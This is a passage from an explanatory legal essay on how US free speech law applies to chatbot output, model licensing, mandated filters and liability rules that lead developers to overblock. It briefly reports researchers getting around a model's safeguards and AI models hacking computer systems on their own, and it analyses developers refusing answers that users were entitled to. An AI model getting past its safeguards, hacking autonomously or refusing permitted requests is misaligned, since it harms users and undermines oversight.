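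Some critics reach a similar conclusion by arguing that there is no speech without intent to communicate. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* cites a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which described language models as stitching words together by probability, without reference to meaning. This argument depends on a disputed account of what models do, and it may become harder to defend as they improve. Salib's argument does not depend on that account, because he can grant that a model speaks and still say that it, like most foreigners abroad, has no rights under the US Constitution.

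Salib, who also advises the Center for AI Safety, worries that fully protecting AI outputs would endanger laws against catastrophic misuse. A rule against instructions for making the nerve agent VX might survive strict scrutiny. But developers cannot control outputs precisely, so he expects that an effective law would also have to cover less dangerous chemicals such as tear gas or rat poison. Courts might strike that law down for restricting too much. The test for incitement would be no easier to meet, because it requires the speaker to have intended to cause lawless action, and a developer usually intends the opposite.

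Barthold replies that removing full protection would let officials control political answers as well as dangerous ones, so a government could make a model avoid awkward episodes in history or redirect someone who wanted help with a petition. Salib answers that lawmakers would have considerable but not unlimited discretion, since users would keep their lesser protection. Even intermediate scrutiny requires an aim other than suppressing ideas, so a law against AI criticism of the president should still fail. The danger is greater when a law has a real safety purpose but also blocks a lot of useful scientific or political content. A lenient test would give the government much more discretion in such cases, and officials could exploit it by describing a political restriction as a safety measure.

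### Products and defects

Product liability law does not depend on who is speaking. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by a defective design, and a company that sells a chatbot has designed it and put it on the market. Under this approach, courts should judge a chatbot that harms a child by the same tests as any other consumer product, including whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

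The objection is that books and films are products too. Barthold accepts that a state may regulate a chatbot's energy use or cybersecurity but regards a rule about its output as a speech rule, whatever the statute calls it. Precedent supports the objection. The American Enterprise Institute's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* finds ample authority for the claim that courts regularly dismiss product and negligence suits over harmful media, including cases in which a minor died.

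The product argument still applies to features that can be judged without considering which opinions the chatbot expresses, such as an age check, a limit on session length or a notice that the user is talking to a machine. It doesn't extend to a claim that the company should have trained the chatbot to say something different. A rough test is whether the alleged defect would remain if the conversation had been about gardening.

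### Garcia v. Character Technologies and the cases since

These positions were at issue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case of first impression according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by FIRE, a free speech organisation. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after prolonged exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued the developer and Google for product liability, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case and compared its chatbots to video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). It also argued that a ruling for Garcia would violate millions of users' rights to engage in and receive protected speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not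 Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of the claims. She reasoned that the company had to explain how chatbots resemble media that courts already protect, not just show that they do. Courthouse News quotes her as finding that the company had failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about whether a human had made an expressive choice. She also let the product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

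The ruling was narrower than some of its critics suggest. Conway wrote that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", which left the company free to try again with more evidence. She also allowed it to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to MTSU, a university reference site on the First Amendment. But a right to receive speech seems to require that the output be speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the company's own First Amendment role had become unclear. Salib's theory could resolve the tension by treating the output as speech from a speaker without rights, but the judge did not adopt it. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and a trial judge's order does not bind other courts.

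The most prominent challenge of 2026 has also left the question open so far. Minnesota's nudification law, which took effect on August 1, forbids companies to let users make realistic images that add intimate body parts to a picture of an identifiable person. xAI, the developer of Grok, calls the law an overbroad, content-based restriction. Judge Donovan Frank refused in September to suspend it, mainly because xAI had delayed suing and failed to show irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported. On October 2 the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI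 Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so neither side can cite it on whether AI images are speech.

Other courts may decide the question first. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on a widow who is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company. Outside speech law, a federal appeals court has treated an AI agent as a tool. It ruled in August that under the federal hacking statute, a person gains access to a computer, rather than the agent (Masnick, 2026, *Ninth Circuit*). Identifying that person can be difficult, as can identifying the person behind a chatbot's words.

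### Who loses when a model refuses

Each position gives a different account of what happens when a model declines a request, and of what a government does when it interferes.

| Position | A law forces a refusal | The developer chooses to refuse | A law forces an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer speaks | The state silences the developer | The developer's own silence | The state compels the developer to speak |
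| Only users have rights | The state injures the user as reader or writer | No constitutional injury | Usually no injury to the user |
| Nobody with rights speaks | An indirect burden on users, under a lenient test | No constitutional injury | Few First Amendment obstacles |
| The system is a product | A safety rule, open to challenge if it targets ideas | A design feature | A performance requirement, open to the same challenge |

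If only users have rights, a user harmed by a forced refusal may never find out, because the model may decline without mentioning the statute. Few people would sue over one missing answer. Developers will therefore bring most of the cases, so Conway's willingness to let a company assert its users' rights matters. xAI said it would suspend features for Minnesota users out of concern about fines, so those users would have lost the features while the company made the arguments.

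If the developer is the speaker, its refusal to produce lawful sexual fiction resembles a magazine's decision not to print a story. The user can still call the refusal censorship in the philosophical sense. But the First Amendment protects it, and a law requiring the model to write the story would be the constitutional problem.

Salib's position that no one is speaking when a model produces an answer makes it easier for government to prohibit dangerous answers, such as a recipe for nerve gas. It also makes it easier for government to compel answers, such as an official account of an election. Users could object to such an order as listeners, but the developer could not object as a speaker.

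The choice of position matters most for a law that deliberately covers harmless requests. Suppose Congress required every developer to block virology questions as broadly as Anthropic's filter does. Under Volokh's approach, the government would have to justify blocking the student's coursework questions under strict scrutiny, and the wide safety margin would be hard to defend. Under Salib's approach, the margin could be acceptable if students still had textbooks and teachers, even though the student would lose the same answer.

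## Prior restraint: forbidding speech before it happens

A prior restraint is an official order or licensing scheme that forbids speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other kind of speech restriction. AI refusals and filters also stop text before anyone reads it, but the comparison mostly fails for rules that companies adopt on their own. It does fit some of the steps the US government took in 2026 to control the release of AI models.

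### From press licensing to the hydrogen bomb

England's Licensing of the Press Act of 1662 required printers to get official approval before publishing a book. Parliament let the act lapse in 1695, and in 1769 the jurist William Blackstone defined the liberty of the press as the absence of "previous restraints upon publications". He thought the government could still punish a printer for criminal material after publication. American law now limits that punishment too, but it has a separate, stricter rule against prior restraint.

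The Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near published a Minneapolis weekly, the *Saturday Press*, that mixed antisemitic abuse with accusations that the police chief and other officials protected gangsters. A state law let judges close "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as public nuisances, and a judge permanently barred Near from publishing one. If Near had tried again, the judge could have punished him for contempt unless he showed that his charges were true and his motives good. Chief Justice Hughes, writing for a 5–4 majority, called this the essence of censorship. Officials who thought a newspaper had defamed them could sue for libel instead. Hughes left room for exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

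Forty years later the government tried to use such an exception. In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The government argued that the documents endangered national security and persuaded courts to halt publication for about two weeks while the case was heard. The Supreme Court then ruled six to three that the government had not justified the restraint. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of proposals to restrict dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) describe the test from this case as whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Those words come from a concurrence by Justice Stewart that only Justice White joined, but lawyers often use them to summarise how much the government must prove. White also thought the government might be able to prosecute the newspapers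 after publication, so for him the outcome could depend on when the government acted.

The government won *United States v. Progressive* (1979) before a single trial judge in Wisconsin. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out how a hydrogen bomb is designed, largely from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to print his article. The Atomic Energy Act treats such information as "born secret", meaning classified from the moment anyone creates it. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication, reasoning that the risk of nuclear annihilation if he wrongly allowed the article outweighed the harm to the magazine's rights if he wrongly stopped it. About six months later another newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The decision is the best American precedent for suppressing hazardous technical information,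 but no higher court reviewed it, so no other court has to follow it.

### Why courts treat advance restraints as worse

*The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955), by the law professor Thomas Emerson, gives the standard explanation of why prior restraint threatens speech more than later punishment does. A licensing office examines everything, while a prosecutor has to pick cases, so licensing brings far more speech under official control. It also makes suppression easier, because a licenser can simply reject a work, while a prosecutor must gather evidence and persuade a jury. Approval can come too late, as when a licenser clears an election pamphlet after the vote. If the licenser rejects the pamphlet, the public cannot judge whether the decision was reasonable because it has not read the pamphlet. Emerson added that licensers tend to find objectionable material because finding it is their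 job.

John Jeffries, another law professor, objected in *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983) that courts had defined the category too broadly. Emerson's reasons fit a licensing office much better than a court injunction, which usually names the people it binds and follows argument before a judge. A vague criminal statute may frighten many more people into silence, even though it formally applies only after they speak. Jeffries thought courts should instead examine how much speech a rule suppresses and how officials apply it.

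Someone who violates an injunction, unlike someone who breaks an ordinary criminal law, generally cannot argue in defense that it was unconstitutional. They have to obey it and appeal, which is why the *Times* stopped publishing the Pentagon Papers until it won. Jeffries' objection is therefore convincing for an injunction that follows a full hearing but less so for a temporary order, and it does not weaken the case against licensing.

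Licensing can still be constitutional if its procedures adequately protect speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore theatre owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that it would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because an exhibitor whose film was rejected had to start a court case, and no rule guaranteed a quick decision. After *Freedman*, the censor must either approve a film or go promptly to court and prove that the First Amendment does not protect it. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must rule promptly. In other cases the Court has required clear standards, so that licensing officials cannot favour speech they like.

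### Whether a refusal or a filter is a prior restraint

One argument for applying this doctrine to chatbots is that their refusals and output filters resemble the licensing of English printers. A refusal or filter acts before there is any audience, follows a standing rule, gives the user no hearing, and puts the burden on the user to rephrase the question, prove good faith or go elsewhere.

The similarity in timing proves little, because a newspaper editor also rejects articles before any reader sees them, and nobody calls that a prior restraint. Moreover, licensers had a manuscript in front of them, whereas the user who asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand may have had only an idea.

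As a standing rule, Anthropic's virology filter looks more like licensing. It checks every question put to the model, and blocking one more takes the company almost no effort, so Emerson's points about breadth and ease apply fully. But courts object to licensers who have too much discretion, and a written rule reduces discretion. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that gave a mayor almost unlimited discretion over who could place newspaper racks on public property. By that standard, the refusal to write the Thai flyer is worse than the filter, because it follows no known written rule.

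The complaint about hearings is mostly correct. Under *Freedman*, a government censor would have to provide an appeal to someone independent. Users can rephrase a question, accept the fallback model's answer or apply for looser safeguards, but none of these is an appeal to someone independent of the company.

The user does carry a burden, and Anthropic's verification programme for scientists works rather like a licence. But scientists need permission only for the company's help, not to open a textbook, ask a colleague or publish what they already know.

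A company's own rule differs from a prior restraint mainly because it has no official authority and carries no penalty for speaking anyway. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court described prior restraints as "administrative and judicial orders" that forbid communications in advance. The government had seized a man's chain of adult bookshops after convicting him of selling obscene material. The Court held that the seizure was a punishment, not a prior restraint, because no order stopped him from opening another shop with other assets. A user whose request is refused has even more freedom than he did. The person in Australia can write the flyer by hand and give it to passers-by, and Google cannot punish them for it. A developer can close a user's account, but that ends its own service and does not forbid the user to speak.

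Emerson's account of incentives is still useful for judging developers. The public will blame a company more readily for a dangerous answer than for a useful answer it withheld, so its staff have reason to block too much. Outsiders also struggle to judge answers they never see. These are good reasons for a company to give notice, explain its rules and let a person review mistakes, even though no court applying the prior restraint doctrine would order it to.

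### Source code and model weights

Both missing elements are present when a government requires a company to get a licence before releasing a model. A court would still have to decide whether the licence restricts speech or merely controls a product. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the United States once regulated much as it regulated weapons exports.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it and its source code, the version that programmers write and read. The government told him he needed a licence. In 1996 a federal trial court held that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gave officials too much discretion, set them no firm deadline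 and provided no effective review by a court. The panel relied on the way scientists use source code to explain ideas to one another, and it stressed that much software is not expressive. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they decided it, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials allowed him to export the printed chapter containing the code but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also told the lower court to consider what the code could do when run. A court can therefore accept that code is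 speech and still uphold a control on its function. According to Mark and Scher, courts have since upheld many such controls, including controls on software for simulating nuclear reactions and files for making untraceable guns.

An AI model is further from ordinary speech than Snuffle was. Its weights are numbers produced by training, often billions or more, and nobody can read them as an argument. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, makes the same distinction because weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. Another essay in Lawfare disagrees, describing language models as models of expressive activity with a strong claim to count as "pure speech" themselves.

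That argument relies too much on what the model consists of. A printing press is not speech either, but the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspaper ink and paper in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) because it burdened the press. A law that stops people from using a model likewise cuts them off from everything the model would have written for them. If, as Volokh argues, the usual rules on prior restraints cover AI output, a government cannot escape those rules just by regulating the weights. A licensing requirement is better judged by what an official has to examine before granting the licence. Checking whether thieves could steal the weights has little to do with speech, but checking how the model answers questions about elections would be close to the old press licensing.

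### Licensing models before release

Mark and Scher, who work at organisations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, examine two policies a government might adopt. One would classify dangerous AI research, and the other would require official approval before a company releases a model's weights or sells access to it. They think courts would treat these policies quite differently.

Classification becomes what Mark and Scher call a classic prior restraint once the government enforces it to block publication. In the Pentagon Papers case, court orders stopped the *Times*, not the "secret" label. To stop a researcher from publishing a paper on AI, the government would have to meet something like Stewart's test. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power the way the bomb had demonstrated nuclear power's. The government now has more evidence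 of danger, including several incidents in 2026 in which AI models hacked other computer systems on their own. It would still have to connect the danger to the particular paper, which is difficult when a finding only makes future systems somewhat more capable.

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about government approval of models, which they call an administrative prior restraint. They would give developers four safeguards drawn from *Freedman* and related cases: clear standards for approval, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a denial. They cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) to argue that a content-neutral scheme would not need these safeguards. This slightly overstates *Thomas*, in which the Court excused a permit system for park events from *Freedman*'s procedures but still expected standards clear enough for a court to enforce.

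Tests of a language model are also unlikely to be content-neutral. Mark and Scher say that regulators would be trying to contain dangerous conduct, such as hacking or seeking power, and contrast this with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which avoids discussing the Tiananmen Square protests. But they admit that a model acts almost entirely by producing text, and that safety training can change its political leanings as a side effect. They expect tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons to depend on content, which would trigger strict scrutiny.

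Mark and Scher think such tests could survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They reason that if a future danger was enough in *Holder*, it could be enough for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. This supports the government's interest but not necessarily its method, because the law in *Holder* was a criminal prohibition and did not require anyone to get approval before publishing.

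In 2026 the US government began to control releases without a licensing statute. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to test models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary review. Developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), that part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

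Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department used a power to tell a single company in confidence that a licence rule applies to it, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. By July 1 the government had lifted the controls, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

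Commerce's order falls well short of the four safeguards. Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, but its letter covered nearly all foreigners and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The licence requirement put the burden on Anthropic. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, though constitutional claims are still possible. The government reversed itself within three weeks, but no law required it to act that fast.

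That does not settle whether the order was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Commerce was apparently worried about cyberattacks rather than opinions, and a court might see the order as a control on a technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered the government's legal authority plausible while the facts remained unclear. The *Harvard Law Review* essay is more sceptical. A person who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, not the weights or source code, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has exported the model. The company Legion Legaltech made a similar argument in a lawsuit on June 23. American users have the most natural free speech claim. They lost access to answers on every subject because of an order aimed at foreigners, and *Lamont v. Postmaster General* gives them some basis to object as readers.

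The voluntary review is harder to classify. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that no developer could regard such a request as optional after what had happened to Anthropic. The Center opposes the administration politically, but the technology journalist Lee (2026) described the situation in much the same way in a newsletter article, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Supreme Court has recognised since *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that informal threats can operate as a prior restraint, so a review described as voluntary may still be one.

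Secrecy is the clearest problem with this system. The administration reportedly completed the review framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Without published standards, outsiders cannot tell whether officials delay a model because it can break into computers or because they dislike its politics. The Center, whose article Conner also wrote, worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as the price of approval. It has no example of this, but licensing without clear standards makes such abuse hard to detect.

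A mandatory scheme could be easier to defend than the voluntary one if Congress wrote the safeguards into it. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues for compulsory review of hacking ability, because a voluntary scheme cannot bind a reckless developer. Whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw is also fairly objective, which would limit officials' discretion. But the executive order classifies the government's testing process, so a developer might struggle to challenge the result. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because the safeguards would burden the government little if weights are unprotected, and might keep courts from striking down the scheme if they are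 speech.

A state could also ask a judge for an injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. *Near* also involved an injunction, but this one would forbid building a system rather than publishing anything in particular. OpenAI would first have to persuade the court that building a model is expressive.

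### Filters that the law requires

A law can also require a company to screen speech without any official reviewing it. Hannah Bloch-Wehba examined such laws, mainly as they apply to social media, in *Automation in Moderation* (2020). Governments in Europe and elsewhere were pressing platforms to automatically detect copyright infringement, terrorist material and other unlawful posts before anyone could see them. Bloch-Wehba argues that this has a machine decide before publication what a court would otherwise decide afterward, and makes it easier to monitor users. It can also benefit the largest platforms, which are best able to build the filters.

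A legally required filter has official authority that a company's own filter lacks. The penalty usually falls on the company, but the filter still blocks the user's speech. In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal court struck down a Pennsylvania law that required internet providers to block sites containing child pornography. Providers had cut off more than a million innocent sites while trying to block fewer than 400. The court found that the scheme was a prior restraint without adequate procedures, even though the First Amendment does not protect child pornography.

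European law gives legislators more room to restrict speech in advance. Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a platform is liable for infringing uploads unless it makes its best efforts to obtain permission and to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to strike down the duty to keep works out. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court agreed that large platforms could comply only by filtering uploads before they appeared. It also held the legislature responsible for the resulting limit on free expression, even though private companies operated the filters.

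The Court nonetheless upheld the duty because the directive contained safeguards. Platforms may not use a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads, since it could block a parody or a quotation along with a pirated film. Copyright owners must supply the information needed to identify their works, and platforms need not block material if they would have to assess independently whether it is lawful. Users must have a quick way to complain, and a person must review the decision. *Freedman* required the censor to go to court, while the EU Court accepted an automatic block followed by a complaint to the platform.

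A law requiring every developer to block virology as broadly as Anthropic does would fit this reasoning poorly. A copyright filter can compare an upload with a film supplied by the owner, but there is no equivalent file for identifying dangerous explanations of a virus. The deliberate safety margin in Anthropic's filter would also count against the law, whereas laws against nudified photographs cover a narrower class of output. A European court might tolerate more mistakes to prevent a pandemic than to protect a film studio, because it weighs the harm on each side. Even then, a right to complain would help less than it does for uploads. A parody restored a few days late keeps most of its value, but a student whose coursework is due tomorrow gains little from winning an appeal next week.

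## Collateral censorship: liability that makes intermediaries overblock

A government can cause a company to block speech, without requiring a licence or a filter, by making it pay for harm done by speech it carries and leaving it to decide what to block. A cautious company will then block some lawful speech too. Lawyers call this collateral censorship, meaning that one private party suppresses another's speech to avoid being held liable for it.

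The threat of liability counts as government action even when a private plaintiff brings the suit. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment applies to libel suits between private parties, because a state court that applies state law to punish speech is using state power. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), an analysis from the free speech organisation FIRE, suggests that lawsuits may restrict chatbots more than any statute or executive order.

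### From the bookseller to the internet provider

The idea goes back to *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller who had been sentenced to jail. The Court assumed that his book was obscene and therefore unprotected. But it reasoned that sellers who could be jailed over books they had not read would stop stocking lawful ones too, so "the bookseller's burden would become the public's burden".

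The city had compared its ordinance to food laws, which can punish even a careful seller. The Court said that the Constitution allows a state to make food distributors "the strictest censors of their merchandise", but that the First Amendment bars it from treating booksellers that way. The distinction matters again because lawyers now compare chatbots both to books and to defective goods.

In *Smith*, the Court did not say how much a bookseller must know before the state can punish him, or whether the state could require him to investigate a suspicious book. It also accepted that any obscenity law would make sellers somewhat cautious. Justice Black agreed with the result but thought the victory nearly worthless, because a legislature could add a few words requiring knowledge and booksellers would still fear prison.

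Lawyers usually credit the term "collateral censorship" to the law professor Michael Meyerson. His *Authors, Editors, and Uncommon Carriers* (1995) explained that a distributor gives in sooner than an author because it has no political conviction or pride of authorship to weigh against the cost of a lawsuit. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, developed the idea in *Free Speech and Hostile Environments* (1999), applying it to employers who silence workers for fear of harassment suits. He saw no special problem in some cases, such as making a newspaper answer for its reporters' articles, because the paper and its reporters work as one enterprise. In *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014), he argued that governments increasingly put pressure on the companies that run digital networks instead of on speakers.

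Kreimer (2006), in *Censorship by Proxy*, collected evidence of how internet companies respond to demands to block or remove content. Some of it came from Pennsylvania's site-blocking law, which he had helped to challenge in *Pappert*. In all but one of about 400 cases, internet providers blocked the site without waiting for a court to rule. When one provider insisted on a court order, the state's attorney general issued a press release that in effect accused it of abetting paedophilia. In Europe, researchers sent providers a baseless copyright complaint about an excerpt from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), and the providers readily removed the excerpt. In a similar Dutch test, seven out of ten providers complied.

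These companies were not necessarily hostile to the speech they removed. As Kreimer points out, a provider earns very little from one more customer, and dropping that customer is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer. Often neither the speaker nor the audience finds out that the provider blocked anything, so few people complain.

### Why a carrier blocks more than a speaker would

All liability for speech makes some people keep quiet. Wu (2011) argues in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* that collateral censorship is a separate problem only where the carrier's incentives differ from the original speaker's and the law treats the two alike. A penalty that deters speakers by the right amount will then deter carriers too much. If libel law makes authors themselves too cautious, the obvious remedy is to change it for everyone, not to give carriers special treatment.

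Speakers and intermediaries have different incentives partly because speakers gain more from a post. Someone who posts a complaint about a company may gain a reputation, revenge, or the satisfaction of warning others. The message board gets some advertising revenue, which hardly changes if it deletes the post. They also face different risks, because the poster often knows whether the complaint is true and has the evidence, while the board has thousands of posts to check and little time. The board may therefore delete accurate reports of corporate wrongdoing along with malicious rumours.

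Wu uses the same condition to identify cases where immunity is the wrong remedy. A woman who received an accusation by email and posted it to online discussion groups was taking part in the argument. She had a speaker's reasons for posting it and should be liable as a speaker. An internet provider that promises to scan customers' email for viruses and fails to do so should also be liable. Only the provider could have a duty to keep that promise, so holding it liable doesn't mean applying a law meant for authors to an intermediary.

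### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take two common medicines together. The answer is worth $0.50 to the user and earns the developer $0.01. It has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a $50,000 judgment, equal to the victim's loss. The expected cost of answering is $50,000 divided by one million, or $0.05.

If the developer must pay for all such harm, it loses four cents on average each time it answers, so it blocks the question. But the answer is worth giving, because the user's gain is ten times the expected harm. Someone who received the full $0.50 of value would answer despite the same liability, and this difference in incentives is the gap Wu describes.

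Suppose that over a million answers, users gain $500,000, the developer earns $10,000 and one victim loses $50,000. Under full immunity, the developer keeps answering and owes the victim nothing. The victim of a message-board post can sue whoever wrote it, but a chatbot's victim may have no one else to sue. Immunity also weakens the incentive to prevent harm. A $2,000 change to the model that halved the risk would prevent $25,000 of harm on average, but an immune developer would have no legal reason to make it.

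Another possible rule makes the developer liable only for answers it gives after a complaint. Victims bear any harm before then. Afterwards, the developer again faces a five-cent risk for one cent of revenue per answer, so it blocks the question. It may do so even if the complaint is baseless. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 to assess the complaint, and users ask the question 5,000 times a year. The answers bring in only $50 a year, so blocking them is cheaper for the developer, but it costs users $2,500 a year.

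Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Here reasonable care means spending the $2,000, which leaves the developer $8,000 of its revenue, so it goes on answering. Victims still bear the remaining $25,000 of harm, because a careful developer owes them nothing. The rule also keeps developers answering only if careful ones can win lawsuits cheaply. With one accident in every two million answers, the developer makes $16,000 between accidents, so it will block the question if defending each suit costs more than that.

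| Rule | What the developer does | Gain to users per million questions | Harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for all harm | Blocks | None | None |
| Full immunity | Answers | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Liability after notice | Answers until someone complains, then probably blocks | $500,000 until the complaint | Any harm before the complaint |
| Negligence | Improves the model and answers, if suits are cheap to defend | $500,000 | $25,000 |

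The example assumes the developer cannot raise its price. If it could charge six cents an answer, it could pay for all the harm and still make a profit, much as carmakers build the cost of accidents into the price of a car. Wu doubts message boards can do this, because bargaining with users over individual posts would cost too much. An AI developer that sells subscriptions is better placed, but a flat monthly fee brings in no more when the model answers a risky question. The developer therefore still saves money by blocking the riskiest questions, unless enough subscribers notice and leave.

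### Section 230 and generated text

American defamation law traditionally based a carrier's liability on how much control it had over what it carried. A newspaper was liable for everything it printed, including advertisements. A bookseller was liable only if he knew or had reason to know that a book was defamatory, and a telephone company was not liable even if it knew what a caller was saying.

Early online services did not fit easily into this scheme. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated CompuServe like a bookseller. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated Prodigy like a newspaper because it screened its bulletin boards and advertised that it did. A company could therefore increase its liability by trying to remove harmful posts. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

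Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have applied this protection even when the victim complained and the service refused to act. The statute has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, but for most other claims Congress chose something close to the full immunity in the example.

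Scholars disagree about whether Congress had to give intermediaries immunity. In *Technological Intermediaries and Freedom of the Press*, Mulligan (2013) argues that the government can censor authors through carriers unless carriers have nearly complete immunity. In *Power Without Responsibility*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2008) argues that Congress may choose the liability rule within fairly broad limits. Her position is easier to reconcile with *Smith*, which ruled out punishing a bookseller who did not know what a book contained but did not require immunity for one who did.

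The word "another" makes Section 230 hard to apply to generated text. The statute treats a company as a content provider if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. When a chatbot invents an accusation, no outside author has supplied it. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it would not protect content that ChatGPT creates (Brown 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). The law professor Jess Miers argued that year that Section 230 should cover ChatGPT. But she told Brown that developers at least partly create what their models write, so the law does not protect them. She would prefer a new form of immunity designed for AI.

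Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, expect Section 230 protection to depend on how the system works. A model that only quotes web pages resembles a search engine, and in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) a federal appeals court protected Google from liability for the snippets it shows under search results. A model that writes new sentences is much less likely to be covered. The user's contribution may also matter, for example when someone types in a false accusation and asks the model only to improve the wording.

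This could bring back the problem that Congress wanted to solve. Henderson and colleagues point out that a developer whose system copies a dangerous passage word for word might be immune, while one that trains its model to rewrite such passages more safely might not. Courts have not settled the question, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls Section 230 a "battleground" in the fight over AI liability. Developers therefore cannot count on its protection when they decide what their models may say.

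### The lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

By August 2026 one tracker had counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States, according to Tone. One plaintiff, a Florida pastor, blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a blood clot in his lung. Another, a father, alleges that Google's Gemini coached his son through violent "missions" that ended in the son's suicide.

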